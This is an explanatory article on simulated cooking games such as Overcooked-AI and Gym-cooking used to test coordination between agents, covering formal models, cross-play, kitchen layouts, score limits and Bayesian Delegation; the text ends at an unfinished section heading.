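# Cooking games as tests of coordination between agents: what they measure and what carries over

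## What is a cooking testbed, and why study coordination in one?

A cooking testbed is a small simulated kitchen in which two or more agents prepare food together while researchers measure how well they coordinate. An agent is anything that observes the kitchen and chooses actions, usually a computer program but sometimes a person at a keyboard. The kitchen is a flat grid of squares. Counters, chopping boards, pots and a serving point occupy some of the squares, and the agents move around the others to fetch ingredients, prepare them and deliver the dish. All the agents work for the same score. Each step is simple, and much of the difficulty comes from sharing the kitchen with another agent.

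*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains that difficulty with two people making a salad, who need a chopped tomato and a chopped lettuce on one plate. If one chops the tomato while the other chops the lettuce, they work about twice as fast as a single cook, a challenge the paper calls "divide and conquer". If only one cook can reach the knife and only the other can reach the tomatoes, one has to pass a tomato for the other to cut, which the paper calls "cooperation". The cooks must also always keep out of each other's way, which is a challenge of movement in space and time.

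Researchers call one step of a recipe, such as chopping the tomato, a sub-task. The task allocation specifies which agents work on which sub-tasks, and two agents can work on the same one. The layout is the kitchen's floor plan.

The layout ties allocation and movement together, which makes them harder to study than two separate problems would be. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a kitchen that makes onion soup. A person stands near a cooked soup and a supply of plates, while their partner, a program, faces a second pot that is not yet full. They do best if the person fetches the onion for the second pot and the program plates the cooked soup. This works better than each handling the nearer pot because the person is better placed for filling pots and the program for delivering soup. But the person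 seems to be going for a plate. If the program assumes an ideal partner and goes for a plate too, both are after the same soup and nobody is filling the second pot.

Movement can also spoil a good division of work. One of Wang and colleagues' kitchens forces the agents through a narrow gap between counters, and two agents that try to enter the same square both stay where they are. A division of work that seems ideal if you ignore movement can stall there, while one that seems slower but keeps each cook on one side finishes first. An agent therefore has to plan who does what and which route to take together, because how long each job takes depends on where the other cook will be.

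### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of such a kitchen is the multi-agent Markov decision process, or MMDP, which Craig Boutilier described in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) as a special kind of cooperative game whose players share one utility function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions taken in it, and not on how the situation arose. The model has these parts:

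- n, the number of agents;
- S, the set of states, where a state s is a complete snapshot of the kitchen: where each agent stands, what it holds, and where every ingredient is and in what condition;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i, for example moving north, south, east or west, or staying still;
- T(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′), the probability that the kitchen passes from state s to state s′ when the agents take the actions a₁ to aₙ at the same moment;
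- R(s, a₁, …, aₙ), the reward, a single number that all the agents receive;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Each agent follows a policy πᵢ, a rule that gives an action for every state. The team aims to maximise the expected discounted total reward, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ is all the agents' actions at step t. If γ is 0.99, a soup worth 20 points served at step 50 adds about 12 to the total.

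Wang and colleagues add a set of sub-tasks to this model. Each sub-task has preconditions that determine when it can start and postconditions that determine when it is done, and the recipe only partly determines their order. Once the lettuce and tomato are ready, the cooks can combine them and then plate them, or plate either one first. All three routes produce the same salad, but if neither cook can do every step alone, both have to follow the same route.

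In an MMDP, every agent sees the full state but not the other agents' policies. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that this case is comparatively easy to solve, because one can treat the team as a single decision-maker choosing joint actions, find the best joint policy, and give each agent its own part. But the agents must all hold parts of the same joint policy. If several are equally good and the agents work them out separately, each may pick a different one. According to Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, agents that can all see the whole state, and can each compute every optimal joint policy from it, will fail together only if they choose policies that are immediately incompatible.

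In many real tasks, agents can see only part of the state. A cook, for example, might see only the squares next to it. Researchers model these tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. A Dec-POMDP keeps everything above and adds a set of possible observations Ωᵢ for each agent and a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations after the agents have acted. Because a single observation no longer reveals the whole state, a policy maps an agent's full history of actions and observations to its next action.

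This change makes the problem far harder. By Amato's rough count for a brute-force search, an agent with |Aᵢ| actions and |Ωᵢ| observations has |Aᵢ| to the power |Ωᵢ|ᴴ possible policies over H steps. With five actions, two observations and three steps, that is 5⁸, or 390,625, policies for one agent and about 153 billion pairs of policies for two. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, whose results date from the early 2000s, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the decentralised problem exactly, even for a small number of agents.

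Hidden information does not always matter. Gessler and colleagues note that if a kitchen always starts the same way and nothing in it happens by chance, an optimal team can follow a fixed sequence of actions, so each agent needs to know only the step number and which agent it is. Carroll and colleagues' original two-player kitchen, Overcooked-AI, is fully observable, so it belongs with the easier model.

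### What "decentralised" covers

A team is decentralised when each agent chooses its own actions without a central controller, however the agents were trained. Amato distinguishes three arrangements for training and execution. In the first, a central controller uses every agent's information during both. In the second, which he calls the most common, the agents train with shared information, which may include one another's policies, but each then acts only on its own observations. In the third, the agents both learn and act separately.

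Kitchen studies use both kinds of decentralised system. Carroll and colleagues trained some of their agents in pairs and then let each act for itself. Wang and colleagues' agents never train together, and each plans without access to what the others have computed. A good score means different things in the two cases, because agents that trained together can start with matching habits. They may look as if they are reading each other's intentions when they are only repeating a routine. Decentralised agents can also be allowed to exchange messages, but Wang and colleagues forbade this both before and during the task.

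### Familiar partners and strangers

Shared training can hide a lot, so an agent's partner in a test matters a great deal. In self-play, agents train or work with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with. Two agents that train together in a kitchen with a block of counters in the middle might both learn to walk round it clockwise. They avoid collisions and score well. This is a convention, an arbitrary way of doing things that works only if both partners follow it. Wang and colleagues use "self-play" a little differently, for a team whose members all run the same kind of program but have never trained together.

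Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If a second run happened to settle on walking anticlockwise, an agent from each will meet head-on. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two trained pairs, π₁ and π₂, as

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ],

where the upper number marks the player's position. In words: take the first player from one pair and the second player from the other, do the same the other way round, and average the two scores. With ten training runs, one can fill a ten-by-ten table of scores. The ten entries on the diagonal give the average self-play score and the other ninety give the average cross-play score. Self-play minus cross-play is the self-play/cross-play gap. Wolski and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions, though Gessler and colleagues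 list other causes, among them agents that meet situations they never saw in training.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older problem of building an agent that can join teammates it does not know, with no strategy agreed beforehand. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pick-up football match among strangers. A newcomer may learn about the others as the match goes on, and may treat a fast teammate as a striker, but cannot hold a training session first or dictate how the others play. All the players want the team to win, even if some also have aims of their own.

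Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn the full point. Agents from different training runs have no way to agree on which of the nine to pull, and choosing among them at random earns about 0.11 on average. Two strangers who reason alike can both find the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but training for the best self-play score would never lead them to it.

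Researchers disagree about where zero-shot coordination ends and ad hoc teamwork begins. Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as play in which an agent has no time to adjust its policy and its partner has also prepared to meet strangers. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have the same reward. Wolski and colleagues use a strict definition, in which the agents' designers agree only on a training algorithm. Researchers who study cooking games often use the term more loosely, for coordination with any partner the agent has not met, including a person.

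The strict version raises a practical worry because separate engineering teams would write different programs from the same description, while researchers nearly always run one program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that set its chance events, and count the resulting agents as strangers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by varying the details of one algorithm, Other-Play, and keeping the 11 versions that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points with each other, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring for the usual shortcut, but the test covers only one algorithm in Yokai, which is not a cooking game.

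### Where the kitchens came from

Cooking was an example in this field long before anyone built a kitchen to test agents in. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops a theory of what people or machines must intend and believe to carry out a plan together. In its main example, a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, but they cannot both use one pan at once, and they need a plan for the dessert that both of them know. This example contains much of the later salad problem, though the shared resource is a pan instead of a corridor. One large difference is that Kate and Dan can talk, and Grosz and Kraus expect them to when they notice a conflict.

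Grosz and Kraus chose making a meal as their example because almost every reader knows it first-hand and earlier research on recognising people's plans had used it, though they conceded it might not be an ideal job for robots. It also shares features with the jobs they cared about, including scarce resources, nested steps, a mixture of solo and joint work, and partial knowledge. They thought cooking could be mapped to repair and construction in a straightforward way. Wang and colleagues likewise see features that cooking shares with construction and assembly. Both arguments rest on the structure of the tasks, and neither work tests the comparison on a building job.

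The video game *Overcooked* came out in 2016. In *Co-op Gaming*, a blog post from the game's development, Ghost Town Games explains that it wanted to reward the team over its fastest member, so it gave each order more work than one player could finish in time. The makers also wanted players to shout a lot. Phil Duncan, one of the two founders, had worked in kitchens. He told BAFTA, the British film and games academy, that the aim was a game about teamwork and coordination more than individual skill.

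Carroll and colleagues built the first of the two founding research versions in 2019. They wanted to know whether programs that train only with other programs can work with people, and they found that coordination was not the main difficulty in existing test environments. Wang and colleagues followed in 2020 with Gym-cooking, a salad-making environment. Players of the original game could talk to each other. In both research versions, the agents can move, wait and handle objects but cannot send messages, so each has to infer the other's next action from its movements.

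Gessler and colleagues count Overcooked among the most popular tests of coordination. Part of its appeal is that the steps come in an order, so a researcher can see how far a team got and where it stopped. Behaviour is also easy to watch. Gessler and colleagues find it hard to understand what agents are doing in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that many of the same researchers use, whereas anyone can see two cooks stuck in a doorway. People also need little introduction to the task, which helps when they act as partners or judges. Wang and colleagues showed 45 people recruited online six short scenes of two agents at work and asked which sub-task each agent was doing. Participants could revise their guesses as the scene unfolded and an ambiguous movement became clear.

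## How is a kitchen task built, and what does each layout demand?

The two founding environments set different tasks. In Overcooked-AI, a pair makes the same soup repeatedly until time runs out and is scored on the number of soups. In Gym-cooking, the team tries to complete a single order in as few steps as possible.

### The rules of Overcooked-AI

On every step, each player chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on what the player is holding and facing. For example, a player can take an onion from a dispenser or put one down on a counter. A player faces the way it last moved, but if it walks into a pot or counter, it stays in place and turns to face that object. If both players head for the same square, neither moves. Gessler and colleagues, whose version can reproduce the original, also stop players from swapping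 places.

To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, lift it out with a plate and carry it to the serving point. Each soup earns the whole team 20 points, and the onions and plates never run out. Carroll and colleagues score agents on episodes of 400 steps.

One soup takes nine interactions: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a plate, lift out the soup and serve it. An agent rewarded only for the ninth has little to learn from, so Carroll and colleagues gave small extra rewards during training for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a plate while a soup was cooking and lifting out the soup. They gradually reduced these rewards to zero.

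Later releases changed some of the rules. Overcooked-AI's documentation now describes soups of up to three ingredients. In the blog post *Overcooked*, yuelin301 tested the December 2023 release by hand and found that a player has to interact with the full pot to start it cooking. Larger soups also take longer to cook and earn more points. In one layout file from that release, an onion is worth 21 points with a cooking time of 15, and a tomato is worth 13 points with a cooking time of 7. With these differences, the pair has to decide what to cook as well as who cooks it.

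### The rules of Gym-cooking

Gym-cooking has five actions: north, south, east, west and stay. An agent picks up an object by walking into it, puts it down by walking into a counter, and chops food by carrying it to a knife. All agents move at the same moment, and any that would collide stay where they are. Each can carry one object at a time, though a plate with food on it counts as one. Agents cannot hand things to each other, so to pass a tomato, one has to leave it on a counter for another to collect.

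Wang and colleagues write every sub-task in the form Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Merging an unchopped tomato with a knife gives a chopped tomato. Merging that with an empty plate gives a plated tomato, and merging the plate with the delivery square completes the task. The notation does not specify who should do the merging or, if X and Y can both move, where they should meet. A chopped tomato and a plate can come together on any counter, so two cooks on opposite sides of a divider can share the work.

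Of the three recipes, *Tomato* takes three merges, and *Tomato+Lettuce* takes six because the team chops, plates and delivers each food separately. *Salad*, which puts both foods on one plate, takes five. The team has 100 steps to finish. Wang and colleagues record how many steps it used and what fraction of the sub-tasks it completed, so a team that gets stuck just before delivery still gets partial credit.

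In Gym-cooking, a search program finds the shortest routes from the raw ingredients to the finished dish and gives the agents every sub-task on those routes, so they do not have to discover the recipe. Wang and colleagues tried standard learning methods on the full recipe without this help, and none succeeded within their computing budget. Gym-cooking therefore mainly tests how agents divide a known list of sub-tasks, whereas a trained agent in Overcooked-AI must also learn what the sub-tasks are.

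### The eight kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed most of their five layouts to pose a problem of either movement or strategy. The three Gym-cooking kitchens differ only in where the counters stand, so researchers can test the same recipe with an open floor, a bottleneck or a complete barrier.

| Kitchen | Floor plan | Main demand | Could one cook finish alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overcooked-AI** | | | |
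| Cramped Room | Small shared room with one pot | Movement: the cooks easily collide | Yes |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Separate work areas with different distances to the pots and serving point | Allocation: each cook should do what its side makes quick | Yes |
| Coordination Ring | Narrow loop around a central counter | Movement: the cooks must agree on a way round | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | Separate areas, neither with everything a soup needs | Allocation: the cooks must pass things across | No |
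| Counter Circuit | Larger loop around a long counter | Both: passing onions over the counter saves carrying them round | Yes, but slowly |
| **Gym-cooking** | | | |
| Open-Divider | Cooks can move freely between the two sides | Mostly allocation | Yes |
| Partial-Divider | A narrow gap joins the two sides | Both: the best split of jobs depends on who must use the gap | Yes |
| Full-Divider | A counter confines each cook to one half | Allocation, including two cooks sharing one sub-task | No |

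The labels give the main difficulty, but most kitchens pose others too. For example, CoGrid's *Grid & Layouts*, part of the documentation for a library of grid environments, shows the floor of Coordination Ring as eight squares around a single counter. A cook can reach the two pots only from the same corner square. The second pot doubles how much soup can cook at once, but the cooks still have to take turns in the corner. Each must then get out of the other's way, so it helps if they share a convention about which way to walk around the counter.

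### How many soups can a team make?

A pot that cooks for 20 steps can finish at most 20 soups in a 400-step episode, for 400 points. No real team can reach this, because the pot cooks nothing while the cooks are emptying and refilling it. The plan of Cramped Room, after CoGrid's map, shows how much time that takes:

```
#  #  P  #  #
O  .  .  .  O
#  .  .  .  #
#  D  #  S  #
```

P is the pot, O an onion dispenser, D the plates, S the serving point, # a counter and a dot an open square.

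A cook can use the pot only from the square directly below it, and can reach nothing else from there. Each soup takes four visits to that square, three with an onion and one with a plate. Successive visits are at least two steps apart, because a cook has to step onto the square and then interact. The third onion of a new soup therefore goes in at least six steps after a cook lifts out the previous soup. Cooking takes another 20 steps, so each soup takes at least 26, and the cap falls to 15 soups, or 300 points.

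Fetching the onions lowers it further. In the routine below, cook A starts on the pot square and cook B waits just beneath it with an onion.

| Step | Cook A | Cook B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lifts out the soup | Waits |
| 1 | Steps right | Steps up to the pot |
| 2 | Steps down to the serving point | Adds the first onion |
| 3 | Serves the soup | Steps left, facing the onions |
| 4 | Steps up | Takes an onion |
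| 5 | Turns to the onions | Steps back to the pot square |
| 6 | Takes an onion | Turns to the pot |
| 7 | Waits | Adds the second onion |
| 8 | Steps onto the pot square | Steps left, out of the way |
| 9 | Turns to the pot | Takes an onion |
| 10 | Adds the third onion | Waits |
| 11–29 | Fetches a plate and returns | Moves to the square below the pot |
| 30 | Lifts out the next soup | Waits |

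At 30 steps per soup, the pair makes 13 soups, or 260 points. Filling the empty pot at the start takes about as long as a refill, so the pair still has time for all 13. The cooks can save two more steps per soup by putting onions on the counters while the pot is cooking, which raises the limit to 14.

| What the count includes | Steps per soup | Most soups in 400 steps | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
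| Cooking only | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Cooking and the shortest possible visits to the pot | 26 | 15 | 300 |
| Two cooks, with onions laid out beforehand | 28 | 14 | 280 |
| Two cooks, following the routine above | 30 | 13 | 260 |
| One cook alone | 39 | 10 | 200 |

The ten agents that Gessler and colleagues trained in Cramped Room averaged 259 points in self-play, or about 13 soups. That is 65% of the 400-point cap, but it matches the simple routine and is at most two soups short of the best any team could do.

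The comparison holds only if the episodes were 400 steps long, and Gessler and colleagues don't give a length beside the score. They do match the original's dynamics, and 400 steps is the usual setting. It is the default in both DI-engine, a library for training agents, and CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, a port of Gessler and colleagues' environment. Thirteen soups take at least about 340 steps, which fits within a 400-step episode. In a 1,000-step episode, thirteen soups would mean one every 77 steps, which is far too slow for well-trained agents.

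This check matters because settings differ between versions. CoGrid's *Overcooked* cooks each soup for 30 steps and runs for 1,000 steps, so one pot can produce at most 33 soups, worth 660 points. Having to start the pot by hand adds a step to each soup, which cuts the simple routine from 13 soups to 12. Training rewards can also inflate a score. The settings that yuelin301 lists give 3 points for each onion put in the pot, 3 for a plate and 5 for lifting out the soup, which could add 17 points to every 20-point soup.

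### Compulsory and optional cooperation

The last row of the table matters most for interpreting scores. A lone cook in Cramped Room needs 16 steps to fetch and add three onions, 20 for the cooking, during which it can fetch a plate, and 3 to serve the soup. At that rate it serves 10 soups. A second cook adds only three more with the simple routine, or four if onions are laid out beforehand. Since one cook can score 200 alone, a pair with that score may not be cooperating at all, and two capable cooks who score much less are probably getting in each other's way.

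People are much slower. Carroll and colleagues discarded human games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which they put at 220 points over about 1,200 steps in Cramped Room, or about 73 points per 400 steps. They also list 160 points for Forced Coordination, which cannot be a solo score because neither player can serve a soup alone in that layout.

Optional cooperation also affects what agents learn. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents from the start with a competent imitation of a human player, the agents in most layouts let this partner earn the points and never learned to play well. The researchers had to begin with self-play and introduce the imitation gradually. This problem did not arise in Forced Coordination, where an agent that does nothing earns nothing.

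A kitchen where neither cook can score alone can still be an easy test of coordination. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven training methods with a varied set of unfamiliar partners. The methods performed similarly in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even plain self-play did well. The researchers attributed this to how little the cooks share in those layouts. Differences grew when they added kitchens where the cooks had to pass ingredients in both directions or share a corridor and spare counters. How often the cooks depend on each other seems to matter more than whether one could manage alone.

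### Other choices that change the test

**Full or partial view.** Both founding environments show every agent the whole kitchen. OvercookedV2, a later version by Gessler and colleagues, can limit the view to a set distance. In their experiments, agents saw two squares in each direction, a five-by-five window. Cramped Room is only five squares by four, so a cook in the middle column still sees all of it. A limited view matters more when only one cook can see something the other needs to know, such as a sign showing which soup to make.

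When a kitchen has only one recipe, a cook always knows which dish its partner is making. *ZSC-Eval* found that adding recipes to three of the old layouts widened the differences between training methods. The scoring rule also matters. If a correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one earns nothing, a cook that guesses between two equally likely soups averages 10 points per delivery and can ignore its partner. If a wrong soup loses 20 points, guessing averages zero.

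**Fixed or random events.** The original Overcooked-AI always starts the cooks in the same places. Random starting places make their first moves depend on what they see, so a fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough. Random orders require the cooks to keep reacting throughout the episode. In one CoGrid kitchen, each empty order slot has a 1% chance per step of receiving an order, so a slot stays empty for 100 steps on average, and the team loses 20 points if an order expires.

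Carroll and colleagues also tested their agents with the two cooks' starting positions swapped. The swap mattered most in layouts such as Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where a cook's starting position determines which jobs it can do quickly, or at all.

### Primitive moves or automatic navigation

A designer can have agents choose every step, or have them choose a job such as "get an onion" and let a program walk them there. The same choice arises in kitchens built for language models, such as Collab-Overcooked and DuoCook.

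Carroll and colleagues' planning agent shows how the second approach works. Before play starts, a program computes the best pair of routes for every combination of starting squares and goals. The planner then searches over jobs and looks up how many steps each pair of jobs will take. The program ignores which way the cooks are facing. This cuts the number of routes by a factor of 16, since each of the two cooks can face four ways, but a cook sometimes wastes a step turning.

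The program plans both routes together, so they already avoid collisions. The planner still has to account for distance, but it never has to decide who goes first through a gap or who steps aside. In the 13-soup episode above, only 117 of the two cooks' 800 combined actions are interactions. The other 683, or 85%, are moves, turns and waits, all of which automatic navigation handles for the agent. This removes the main thing Cramped Room was designed to test. Much less is lost in Forced Coordination, because the cooks there never share any floor.

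When agents choose only jobs and a navigation program moves the cooks, the program must either control both cooks or correctly predict the other cook's movements. If it sends each cook along its own shortest path, the two can meet head-on in a gap, and an agent that can choose only jobs cannot back up to let the other through.

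## How can agents divide the work and avoid collisions without talking?

Cooks that cannot exchange messages have to work out from each other's movements who is doing which job. Wang and colleagues designed a method for this, called Bayesian Delegation, and tested it in Gym-cooking.

In this method, each agent independently lists the ways the team could be dividing the open sub-tasks, estimates how probable each one is, and revises the estimates after every step. It then does its own part of the most probable division.

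### From movements to a division of work

Suppose cooks A and B can each start on either of two sub-tasks, chopping the tomato or chopping the lettuce. There are four possible allocations: A takes the tomato and B the lettuce, the reverse, both take the tomato, or both take the lettuce. With n agents and k open sub-tasks, there are kⁿ allocations, so a third cook would bring the total to eight. An allocation has zero probability if it includes a sub-task that cannot start yet, such as plating a tomato that nobody has chopped.

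Every other allocation, written ta, gets a starting weight, or prior, that depends on how quickly the agents could do the jobs in it:

P(ta) ∝ Σ 1 / V(s, T), summed over the sub-tasks T in ta.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and V(s, T) is roughly the estimated number of steps needed to finish sub-task T from the present state s. If the two sub-tasks in an allocation would take 4 and 5 steps, its weight is 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. If they would take 10 steps each, its weight is 0.20. This is only a rule of thumb. Sub-tasks taking 2 and 20 steps get a weight of 0.55, while two sub-tasks taking 5 steps each get 0.40, although a team would finish the second pair much sooner.

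The agent then updates these weights with Bayes' rule, using H, the history of everything the agents have done since the weights were set:

P(ta | H) ∝ P(ta) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, ta)

An allocation gains probability if it makes the observed moves likely. To calculate how likely they are, the agent uses a second equation:

P(aₜ | sₜ, ta) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp[ β × Q(sₜ, aᵢ, Tᵢ) ]

Here Tᵢ is the sub-task allocated to agent i, and Q is the value of action aᵢ for completing it. This value is the negative of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. A soft-max turns the values into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions agent i could have taken. This makes good moves likely and wasteful ones unlikely but still possible.

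The number β sets how efficient the agent assumes everyone to be. When β is zero, the agent treats all moves as random and learns nothing from them. As β approaches infinity, the agent assumes everyone always makes the best move, so a single wasted step is enough to rule out a sub-task. Wang and colleagues set β to 1.3.

The technique is called inverse planning because it reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and finds the actions that reach it. The agent watches another cook's actions, works out what a sensible cook would have done for each possible goal, and checks which goal best fits what it saw.

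An illustration with invented numbers shows how fast this works. Cook B stands midway between a tomato and a lettuce, three steps from each, and can only move towards one or the other. A step towards B's goal has a value of −3. A step away has a value of −5, because B spends that step and then needs four more. With β = 1, the soft-max gives the step towards the goal a probability of e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about 0.88, and the step away about 0.12. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and B steps towards the tomato, the probability that B wants the tomato rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second step the same way raises it to 0.98, while a step back returns it to 0.50. The choice of β changes the speed a great deal:

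| β | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In the full method, the agent multiplies the probabilities of every cook's moves, including its own. It reasons only from what an onlooker could have seen, ignoring its own private intentions. Since all the agents see the same history, they tend to reach similar conclusions about who is doing what. Small differences remain because each agent runs its own planner, which explores partly at random.

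At every step, the agent acts on the most probable allocation, even if another is almost as probable, so it can switch jobs before finishing one. Whenever a sub-task opens or closes, the agent discards its probabilities and calculates new starting weights from the state of the kitchen. It therefore has no long-term memory of its partner. Even if B has left all the chopping to A so far, A calculates the same starting weights for the next job as it would with any other partner.

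Wang and colleagues trace these probabilities through one run of the *Salad* recipe in the kitchen with a narrow gap. For the first seven steps, the only available sub-tasks are the two chopping jobs. At first both agents are unsure who should chop the lettuce, but they gradually come to rank the possibilities in the same order. Later they must choose among the three ways to assemble the salad, and both settle on plating the tomato and then adding the lettuce.

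### Planning the moves

After an agent picks an allocation, it uses one of two planners to choose its move, depending on whether it shares its sub-task with another agent.

If an agent's partner is doing something else, the agent first predicts the route the partner would take if everyone else stood still. It then treats that movement as part of the kitchen and plans its own best route around it. If it predicts that the partner will enter the gap next, it can tell that trying to enter too would waste a step. The prediction is shallow because the imagined partner never reacts to anyone. Two agents that reason this way could each expect the other to keep going, so both would give way.

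If the allocation puts both cooks on the same sub-task, each agent plans as if a central controller moved them both. Each cook has five possible actions, so the controller chooses among 25 combinations at every step. The agent finds the best joint plan and carries out its own half. For example, when a full barrier separates the tomato from the knife, the shortest joint plan has one cook leave the tomato on the dividing counter for the other to pick up and chop, even though nobody programmed passing as a skill. However, each agent makes its joint plan separately, so the two halves may not match.

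Both planners use bounded real-time dynamic programming, an algorithm that simulates possible futures from the current state and keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the cost of finishing. The lower estimate starts as the distance between the objects, ignoring barriers. The upper estimate starts as the sum of the shortest walking routes, ignoring any chance to pass objects. The search stops when the two estimates converge or after 100 simulated runs of up to 75 steps each. Every step adds 1 to the cost, and moving adds another 0.1 to discourage pointless walking.

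The agent uses values from the same planner to interpret other cooks' moves, so if the planner works badly, the agent also misjudges what its partner is doing.

### How well the teams did

Wang and colleagues tested the method in all nine combinations of three kitchens and three recipes, with 20 random seeds for each. They compared it with four simpler agents, most of them made by removing one of its parts:

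| Agent | How it differs from Bayesian Delegation |
|---|---|
| Uniform Priors | Starts with every allocation equally likely, then updates as usual |
| Fixed Beliefs | Has the same starting weights but never updates them from others' moves |
| Divide and Conquer | Never puts two agents on the same sub-task |
| Greedy | Takes whichever sub-task it can finish fastest and ignores what others are doing |

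Besides steps and completed sub-tasks, they counted "shuffles", meaning any action that undoes the previous one, such as stepping left and then right, or picking up a plate and putting it back. Counting shuffles can reveal a failure that counting collisions would miss. Two cooks who meet in a passage can keep sidestepping in unison without ever touching or getting past each other. The drawback is that a cook who steps aside to let someone through and then steps straight back also adds a shuffle.

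In the main test, every member of a team was the same kind of agent:

| Agent | Steps, two agents | Completed | Shuffles | Steps, three agents | Completed | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 | 92% | 1.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 | 91% | 5.0 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62% | 12.0 |
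| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 | 67% | 4.9 |

Bayesian Delegation was the fastest in both team sizes, but the table suggests that in teams of two its speed came more from the informed starting weights than from watching the partner. Removing those weights added 15 steps, while removing the updates added only 2.3, a small difference given standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6. Two Fixed Beliefs agents calculate almost the same weights from the same kitchen, so they will often pick the same allocation without looking at each other.

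Watching mattered more in harder cases. With three agents, the updates saved nearly 7 steps. They also helped with *Salad* in the fully divided kitchen, where both cooks have to follow the same route to the finished dish. Fixed Beliefs agents that start on different routes can recover only by luck. They also get stuck when one holds a plate and the other holds the lettuce for it, because one has to put its object down and neither learns that the other is waiting. Bayesian Delegation agents can break the deadlock because one will yield as long as the team makes progress on some sub-task.

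Greedy and Divide and Conquer cannot represent two agents sharing a sub-task, so they failed in the fully divided kitchen, which accounts for a third of the tests. If all those runs reached the 100-step limit, both agents averaged about 57 steps in the other two kitchens, which is still slow but well below their overall average of 71.

Wang and colleagues stress that their method did not get worse with a third cook, while most of the others did. But it improved by less than one step, perhaps because a recipe with at most six sub-tasks in a small kitchen leaves a third cook little to do. With three agents, Fixed Beliefs had slightly fewer shuffles than their method (1.55 against 1.64), contrary to their statement that their method had fewer than every alternative, although the difference is within the margin of error.

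In this comparison, an agent with no valid sub-task moved at random. Wang and colleagues report that this helped the weaker agents, which otherwise tended to stand still and block each other. It made no difference to Bayesian Delegation, whose agents always have a sub-task. The random moves may account for some of the weaker agents' shuffles.

All five agents also received a ready-made list of sub-tasks and used the same planner. The tests are therefore good evidence of which parts of the method matter, but much weaker evidence of how it would compare with a trained agent or one that had to discover the recipe.

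### Pairing different kinds of agent

Wang and colleagues then put agents of different kinds together, as a test of ad hoc teamwork. This table gives the average number of steps for each of the three better agents with each partner:

| Partner | Bayesian Delegation | Uniform Priors | Fixed Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 36.6 | 38.3 |
| Uniform Priors | 36.6 | 49.8 | 38.0 |
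| Fixed Beliefs | 38.3 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| Divide and Conquer | 59.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 |
| Greedy | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| **Average with other kinds** | **48.3** | **48.8** | **50.0** |

Bayesian Delegation and Uniform Priors seem about equally good with an unfamiliar partner. Wang and colleagues call their method, Bayesian Delegation, the best ad hoc collaborator, but its lead over Uniform Priors is only about half a step, and each average has a standard error of about three quarters of a step. The two averages also cover different partners, because each leaves out the agent's own kind. With the three partners they have in common, Bayesian Delegation averages 52.1 steps and Uniform Priors 52.9.

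The pairings tell us more about why teams succeed. Two Uniform Priors agents need about 50 steps, but a Uniform Priors agent and a Bayesian Delegation agent need 37. A team seems to need only one cook who starts with a sensible idea of who should do what, as long as the other watches and follows. Greedy agents also take 8 to 12 fewer steps with any of the three partners in the table, all of which can plan a shared sub-task.

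These partners are unfamiliar only in how they choose jobs. They work from the same list of sub-tasks and find their routes with the same planner. Bayesian Delegation uses its own planner to predict a partner's moves, so it works best when the partner plans in the same way, which a person or a trained neural network might not do.

### Do people read the scenes in the same way?

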